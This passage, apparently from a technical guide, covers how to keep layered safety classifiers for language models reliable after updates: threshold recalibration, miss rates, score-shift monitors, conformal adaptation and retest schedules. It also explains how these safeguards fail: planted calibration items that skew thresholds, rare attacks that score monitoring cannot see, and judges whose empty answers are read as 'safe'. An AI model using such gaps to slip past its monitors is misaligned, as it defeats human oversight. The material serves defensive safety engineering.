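The developer can correct the threshold by scoring the same stored prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons from the first part of the study, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The stored prompts must resemble current harmless traffic and be protected from tampering, because even a few planted items can produce a threshold that misses most harmful prompts.

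This repair restores the false-positive rate, but it doesn't restore or even measure the miss rate. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught in two data sets, before and after the update with the largest rise in false positives:

| | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 39.6% | 71.3% |
| After the update, old threshold | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| After the update, new threshold | 35.1% | 62.6% |

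With the false-positive rate back at 1%, the miss rate on WildGuardMix was 37.4%, up from 28.7% before the update. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. A developer can't tell these cases apart using harmless prompts, so measuring the miss rate requires labelled harmful examples. These need to include each kind of harm, because a probe can get worse at one kind while its overall results stay the same.

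Setting the new threshold on live traffic is riskier. A developer could choose a threshold that makes the stack flag the same share of traffic as before the update. But if harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic at the same time, and the stack still flags only 1.5% of traffic, it can catch at most 30% of the harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim tested a change of this size, detection fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%.

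### Watching the scores for change

Traffic can also change while the stack stays the same. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests an automatic monitor for such shifts. The monitor compares a fixed set of reference scores with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For each score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 90% of reference scores but only 65% of recent ones are at or below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.25. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on streams with no shift.

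In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 scores after the change. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on a more varied mix of harmless traffic until Leong recalibrated the monitor on such traffic.

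These changes were easy to detect because the reference scores came from harmless prompts and the new ones mostly from harmful prompts. Leong also notes that the test measures how well the monitor detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. In real traffic, a new attack might make up one exchange in 1,000, which can change the true distribution of scores by at most 0.001. With 100 reference scores and 100 recent ones, chance alone produces a statistic above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so the monitor can't detect such an attack. A successful attack also gets low scores, so it looks like harmless traffic. Monitoring scores works better for changes that affect a large part of the traffic, such as a new language, a new group of customers or a software fault.

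Leong also tested a way to adjust a classifier after an alarm, using conformal prediction. This method gives each item a set of possible labels, designed to include the correct one at a chosen rate. The classifier abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. After traffic changes, a second classifier learns to tell old traffic from new, and the method uses it to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new items.

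For three of the four safety classifiers, the adjustment failed without warning. The second classifier separated old from new traffic perfectly, so no calibration example resembled the new items. Every example therefore received the same minimum weight, which left the calibration unchanged. Compressing the data to 32 numbers per item reduced this problem. On one kind of change, it raised the share of label sets containing the correct label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and by 20.5 for ShieldGemma, another guard model. Leong didn't repeat this measurement for the other kinds of change, and the method has no guarantee, so an alarm is better used as a reason to collect and label new examples.

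Comparing layers can reveal attacks that a single layer's scores don't. In one of Leong's experiments, 49 attack prompts got past a classifier. A second classifier that the attack hadn't targeted gave a clearly different score for 37 of them, and the other 12 got past both. Exchanges on which two layers strongly disagree are therefore worth auditing.

A language-model judge that reasons before answering may reach its output token limit before it gives a verdict, and the surrounding software may read the empty answer as "safe". With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid scores on 100 prompts. One of them, OpenAI's o3, needed a limit of 46 tokens for half of its answers to simple harmless prompts to be valid, and 117 for harmful prompts with attack text added. A developer who checked the limit only on harmless prompts could therefore miss the problem. Developers should count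 empty answers as failures and monitor how often they occur.

### What to retest after a change

Some changes need only a partial retest. If a stack combines verdicts by a fixed rule and its layers only read and flag text, the developer can run just the changed layer on the test items and combine its verdicts with the recorded ones from the other layers. A fitted fusion rule takes more work because its weights depend on every layer's scores.

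| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Hardware or software libraries, with the same model weights | Run the affected layer on a few hundred stored items and check that its decisions are the same |
| A guard model or judge in a stack with a fixed rule, including the judge's instructions or token limit | Reset its threshold if it has one, then retest that layer and recalculate the stack's result |
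| A layer in a stack with a fitted fusion rule, or the addition or removal of a layer | Refit the fusion rule, reset the thresholds, then test the whole stack |
| Any threshold, including the one for escalation | Measure the stack's misses and false alarms on items that did not influence the new threshold |
| The model that the stack protects | Check every probe that reads it, refit and recalibrate where needed, then test the whole stack |
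| The definition of harmful content | Label the test items again, add examples of any new category, then test the whole stack |
| New languages, longer inputs, new tools or new types of customer | Test the whole stack on examples from the new traffic |
| A group of similar misses found in an audit or reported by outsiders | Test the whole stack on new examples of the same kind |

Shire and Kim's results give some support to the lightest check in the table. When they ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, the activations differed slightly, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 1%. They tested only one model, so the stored items are still worth running.

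Updating the protected model requires the most retesting if some layers read its responses. The stored responses came from the old model, and the new one may refuse prompts that the old one answered, or answer them in a different style. The developer has to generate new responses, and people or a grader have to label them. The developer can reuse the stored prompts if nobody has used them to improve the stack.

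A developer can check whether a change made the stack worse by running the old and new versions on the same harmful items and comparing only the items where their results differ. Suppose the new version misses 12 items that the old one caught and catches 4 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good and the items independent, a result at least this bad for the new version would occur about 4% of the time. This method needs fewer items than testing each version on a separate set, because items that are easy or hard for both versions don't add noise to the comparison.

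Misses found in an audit make a poor test set, even if nobody has trained on them, because the audit mostly finds misses that scored close to the threshold. A miss rate measured only on them applies to the stack's borderline cases, not to all harmful traffic.

A developer also needs to retest on a regular schedule, because attackers can change their methods without triggering an alarm or any event in the table. The right frequency depends on how quickly new attacks appear and how much harm a miss could cause. A developer could audit high-scoring released exchanges every month to find misses in real traffic, and run a new red-teaming campaign every few months to look for attacks that nobody has used yet.
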